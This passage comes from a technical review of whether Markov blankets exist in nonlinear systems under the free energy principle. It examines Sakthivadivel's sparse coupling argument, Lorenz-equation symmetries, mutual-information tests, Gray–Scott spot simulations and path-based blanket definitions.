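The inequality is correct, but it concerns the average of the terms, while conditional independence depends on their sum. If each of 100 terms is +1 or −1 at random, their average is typically about 0.1 in size and their sum about 10. With 10,000 terms, the average shrinks to about 0.01 while the sum grows to about 100. The Hessian entry is proportional to the sum, so under these assumptions the dependence between inside and outside can grow with dimension while the relative index falls. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that he has proved only "relative" blanketedness, but considers this enough for the conjecture. It is enough only if the blanket is redefined, as he does. His weak blanket allows some dependence, provided that the variables an observer wants to measure are separated on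 some timescale. His argument for why the terms should average to zero is also a physical sketch, in which fast interactions average out on slower timescales.

His extension to nonlinear systems, which the conjecture is about, has a more basic problem. Its inequality bounds the probability that a number is both greater than Φ′ + ε and less than Φ′ − ε, where Φ′ stands for the rescaled nonlinear terms and ε is positive. No number can be both, so the inequality is true but implies nothing about blankets.

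### Where Da Costa and his co-authors went next

Da Costa and Friston also co-wrote *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022), a review that is more confident than Heins and Da Costa. In a footnote, the review treats the sparse coupling conjecture as a guarantee that a weak blanket exists "if the system considered is large enough", citing Sakthivadivel. It acknowledges in the same footnote that in some of the more interesting cases the boundary states are not, strictly speaking, Markov blankets. The two positions are compatible only because "weak blanket" now covers cases in which inside and outside remain dependent.

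More importantly, the review stops relying on the steady-state density. In what Ramstead and colleagues call the most general form of the principle, probabilities are assigned to whole paths through time, and the wiring defines what is inside and what is outside. This addresses the common-cause problem, because once the entire history of the sensory and active states is known, no unknown part of their past can link the internal and external states. Given that history, the paths of the internal and external states are conditionally independent in both linear and nonlinear systems, provided the system has the required wiring, independent noise and a known starting point.

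The drawback of the path version is that the blanket becomes the boundary's whole history, so an observer has to know everything that has happened there, not just its present state. The path version also neither proves nor refutes the 2021 conjecture, which concerns what the present state of the boundary screens off.

Some later work avoids the question by assuming the independence. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an algorithm that divides a high-dimensional system into objects and their boundaries. The algorithm assumes that a simpler, low-dimensional process with a blanket structure underlies the data. It fits that process rather than searching through possible blankets one by one, because their number grows combinatorially with the number of components.

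## Do the Lorenz equations themselves, or other nonlinear systems, have Markov blankets?

The anonymous reviewer who objected that Friston and colleagues' Gaussian fit misses nonlinear dependence also proposed a test of whether the independencies in the Laplace system hold in the Lorenz equations. The reviewer suggested simulating the noisy Lorenz equations many times, sorting the end points into a histogram and computing the mutual information between x₁ and x₃. Unlike covariance, mutual information is zero only if two variables are independent, so it can reveal nonlinear dependence. As the number of runs grew, the estimate would shrink towards zero if x₁ and x₃ were independent, or level off at a small value if they were only approximately independent. The reviewer suggested a similar test of the blanket in the coupled pair.

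### What a Gaussian fit misses

Part of the answer follows without simulation from a symmetry of the Lorenz equations, which stay the same if x₁ and x₂ both change sign. With symmetric noise, the states (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (−x₁, −x₂, x₃) are therefore equally probable in the long run. A quadratic surprisal with this symmetry can't contain a term in x₁x₃ or x₂x₃, because either term would change sign, so the Hessian has zeros for both pairs, however strongly x₃ depends on the other two variables.

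And x₃ does depend on them. In the steady state, the averages of x₃ and x₃² no longer change. Without noise, the third Lorenz equation then gives

E[x₁x₂] = βE[x₃] and E[x₁x₂x₃] = βE[x₃²].

Multiplying the first equation by E[x₃] and subtracting it from the second gives

Cov(x₁x₂, x₃) = β Var(x₃).

If x₃ were independent of x₁ and x₂, the left side would be zero and x₃ could not vary. Adding noise of variance 2Γ₃ to the third equation subtracts Γ₃ from the right side, so the covariance is then zero only if x₃ varies no more than the noise alone would make it vary. On the butterfly, x₃ varies far more than that at the noise level Friston and colleagues used. So x₃ is not independent of x₁ and x₂ in the Lorenz equations, although it is in the Laplace system.

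The coupled pair has a similar symmetry, under which x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅ all change sign together. This symmetry explains eight of the twelve zeros in the Hessian, those that pair x₃ or x₆ with one of these four variables. It does not explain the other four, which are x₁–x₅, x₂–x₄, x₂–x₅ and x₃–x₆. The blanket relies on four zeros, and the symmetry explains two of them (x₂–x₆ and x₃–x₅) but not the other two (x₂–x₅ and x₃–x₆).

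This also weakens the example as evidence for the sparse coupling conjecture. In Friston and colleagues' coupled equations, only the pairs x₁–x₃ and x₄–x₆ have one-way influence, and the symmetry makes both entries zero in any Gaussian fit that respects it. The example therefore doesn't support the boldest part of the conjecture, that two states are conditionally independent even if one drives the other.

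Without noise, the two Lorenz systems can synchronise perfectly, so that x₁ = x₄, x₂ = x₅ and x₃ = x₆ at all times. Knowing the supposed blanket states, x₁ and x₄, then still leaves many possible values of x₂, because the Lorenz attractor contains points with the same x₁ but different x₂. Also knowing x₅ determines x₂ exactly, so the inside and outside are completely dependent given the supposed blanket. Weak noise would reduce this dependence, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

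### A direct test of the coupled equations

The quantity the reviewer wanted for the coupled pair is the conditional mutual information. For an inside μ, an outside η and a blanket b, it is the average of

ln [ p(μ, η | b) / ( p(μ | b) p(η | b) ) ]

over all the states the system visits. It is zero if and only if b is a Markov blanket.

Conor Heins, the second author of the chaos paper, later joined Aguilera and colleagues in estimating this conditional mutual information for the coupled Lorenz equations. They ran 10 million simulations from random starting points, divided the range of each of the six variables into 25 bins and counted how many runs fell into each combination of bins. The estimate was close to zero with the coupling switched off but clearly above zero with it on, so they concluded that the coupled system has no Markov blanket.

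The design uses 25 bins for each of six variables, which makes about 244 million cells, or 24 for every run. Sparse counts like these tend to inflate estimates of mutual information. The uncoupled control suggests that this error was small, since it would have affected the control too.

However, the control can't rule out an error caused by the width of the bins. Runs in the same cell still differ slightly in x₁ and x₄. If those differences are correlated, they can make the inside and outside look dependent even in a system with an exact blanket. This can't happen in the uncoupled control, where x₁ and x₄ are unrelated. The coupled Laplace system would have been a better control because it has an exact blanket.

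The equations that Aguilera and colleagues print also differ from the original ones in that they have no noise term and the coupling parameter is 0.5, whereas Friston and colleagues used −1/2 in an equation of the same form. With the printed value, the coupling pushes the two systems apart instead of pulling them together. This may be a misprint, and Aguilera and colleagues report no run with the opposite sign. The synchronisation argument applies to the original sign, though, so there is evidence against a blanket for either sign.

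### Blankets and irreversibility

Aguilera and colleagues' other example is a kinetic Ising model, a network of units called spins that each take the value +1 or −1. Each step updates one spin, whose chance of becoming +1 rises with a weighted sum of the spins that influence it. The model has six spins, with no direct connection between the internal and external ones. Because six spins have only 64 possible states, Aguilera and colleagues could calculate the steady state exactly, without sampling error.

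If the spins in each pair influence each other equally strongly, the network settles into equilibrium. The log-probability of a state is then a sum of terms for connected pairs. No term contains both an internal and an external spin, so the blanket is exact.

Aguilera and colleagues then made the influences unequal, drawing 10,000 random sets of weights. The conditional mutual information was no longer zero, and it tended to rise with the entropy production, which measures how easily one could tell whether a film of the network was running forwards or backwards. The rise was most noticeable near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

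This is a problem for the free energy principle because its advocates want to apply it to living things, which are far from equilibrium. It also weakens Friston's reply that the earlier counterexamples were linear, since this network is nonlinear and still has no blanket. But we can't infer from six spins what happens in large systems, and Aguilera and colleagues say the idea that high dimension guarantees blankets is speculation.

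### Self-replicating spots

A larger test uses the Gray–Scott model, which looks more like a population of organisms. In this model, a chemical called the activator consumes a substrate to make more of itself, while both diffuse across a surface. At some settings, the activator forms spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated such spots on a grid of about a million points and measured whether their boundaries separate inside from outside.

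For each spot, Pearson took the average activator concentration in its core as the internal state and the average in a surrounding ring as the external state. The main candidate for the blanket was the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the boundary, and the other was each chemical's concentration there. The table gives the dependence between the internal and external states across 96,315 observations of spots, in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The last column gives the correlation that two Gaussian variables would need for the same dependence.

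| What the observer knows | Dependence (nats) | Equivalent Gaussian correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the boundary | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 | 0.34 |

Knowing the flux makes the inside and outside more dependent. Pearson attributes this to flux being a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Diffusive flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Once that difference is known, learning one concentration helps predict the other, even if the two were initially unrelated. Knowing the boundary concentrations reduces the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

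A thick boundary worked much better. Pearson added a band of the surrounding field to the blanket and measured the dependence between the core and the region beyond the band. Once the band was 24 pixels wide, slightly more than the radius of a spot, the dependence was at most 0.005 nats, compared with 0.173 for flux alone on the same measure. But a band of only 16 pixels also screened off disks placed where there were no spots. So the screening is a property of diffusion and doesn't distinguish a spot from any other patch of the surface.

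Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as it might if the spots were performing some kind of inference. But a simple measure of how far a spot's profile departs from the average followed almost the same curve. The free energy showed this pattern even though neither candidate boundary was a blanket, so the pattern is not evidence of inference.

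Pearson lists several limits on the result:

- The internal and external states are single averages. This can't create the dependence as long as the regions averaged over don't themselves depend on the concentrations, but in the simulation the spots' boundaries are drawn from the concentrations.
- The model has no noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes a noisy steady state.
- The simulations cover one setting of one model.
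- The test uses the state of the boundary at a single instant, whereas a blanket may more naturally involve its history.

The boundary concentrations are also only two averages, which can't represent everything that happens around the edge of a spot. A complete description of a thin boundary might screen better than they do. Pearson therefore claims only that the boundary variables tested are not blankets.

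### Blankets that include the past

Researchers have responded to such failures partly by changing the definition of a blanket. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that we rarely have reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often have reason to expect them to be dependent. Under mild assumptions, however, internal and external states are independent given the whole history of sensory and active states.

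A small example shows the difference. Suppose a blanket state b drives both an external state η and an internal state μ:

db/dt = −b + noise

dη/dt = −η + b + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + b + noise,

with independent noise of variance 1 in each equation. In the steady state, η and μ have a correlation of 1/3. After fixing the present value of b, a correlation of 0.2 remains, because both states also carry traces of earlier values of b. An observer with the full record of b can calculate those traces and subtract them. Only independent noise is left, so the correlation is zero.

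The remaining 0.2 is a simple form of memory. An animal that saw a predator go behind a rock has information about where the predator is, even if its eyes and ears now register nothing. A Markov blanket at a single moment would rule this out, because the animal's internal states could then carry no information about the predator beyond what is in its present sensory and active states. Defining the blanket over histories instead allows for memory, which any account of perception needs.

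*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result for whole paths. If the noise is independent and the states are coupled as the free energy principle requires, the negative log-probability of a path is a sum of four parts, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. Each part measures how far the actual motion of those states departs from the flow. No part contains both external and internal states, so once the sensory and active paths are fixed, the sum separates into one term for the external path and one for the internal path, which makes the two paths independent.

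The proof applies to every system with this wiring, so finding such a blanket adds no information beyond the wiring itself. Interpreting the internal paths as beliefs requires a further assumption, that different blanket paths lead to different most likely internal paths. Friston and colleagues argue that many systems will satisfy this assumption, but don't prove it for any particular nonlinear system.

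For their calculations, they represent a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment, and they require smooth noise, which the 2021 paper does not. The equations for these quantities leave out some derivatives of the flow. They are exact for linear systems but accurate only over short times for nonlinear ones, which matters particularly for chaos. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, object that the paper relies on "relevant" time intervals without saying how long these are, and question whether the approximation works for systems that wander between different kinds of behaviour. The approximation restricts the calculations more than the independence result, which follows from how the variables are coupled.

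### Boundaries that move

Both of these approaches still assign each variable permanently to the inside, the outside or the boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, presents an algorithm that lets these labels change over time, although a component can't pass from inside to outside without first belonging to the boundary. This allows for objects that exchange matter with their surroundings. In a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the reaction zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and the labels moved along the fuse with the flame. In 2013, Friston had used a candle flame as an example of something without a blanket.

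Beck and Ramstead state that systems with the right wiring do not generally have steady states with Markov blankets, and they rely on paths instead. But their version of the path result is too broad, because it lets the flow of the boundary depend on both the inside and the outside. If a boundary variable responds to the sum of an internal and an external state, its path carries information about that sum, so once the path is known, learning one state helps to predict the other. This is the collider effect that Pearson found with flux. The inside and outside are independent given the boundary's path if each boundary variable responds to only one side, as in the path proof by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues. Beck and Ramstead's fitted model excludes direct links between inside and outside, but doesn't impose this condition.

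Allowing boundaries to move also creates far more candidate objects. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every component has a blanket at every moment, so having one is not enough to make something an object. They therefore also use parsimony to decide what counts as an object, preferring the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. The resulting method can pick out flames and waves as objects.

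They also applied the algorithm to a single Lorenz system. It labelled the state "object" near one wing of the butterfly, "environment" near the other and "boundary" during the crossings. These labels divide the path into stages rather than dividing the three variables into an inside and an outside. Because the system has only one label at a time, an object and an environment never exist together, so a boundary can't make one independent of the other.
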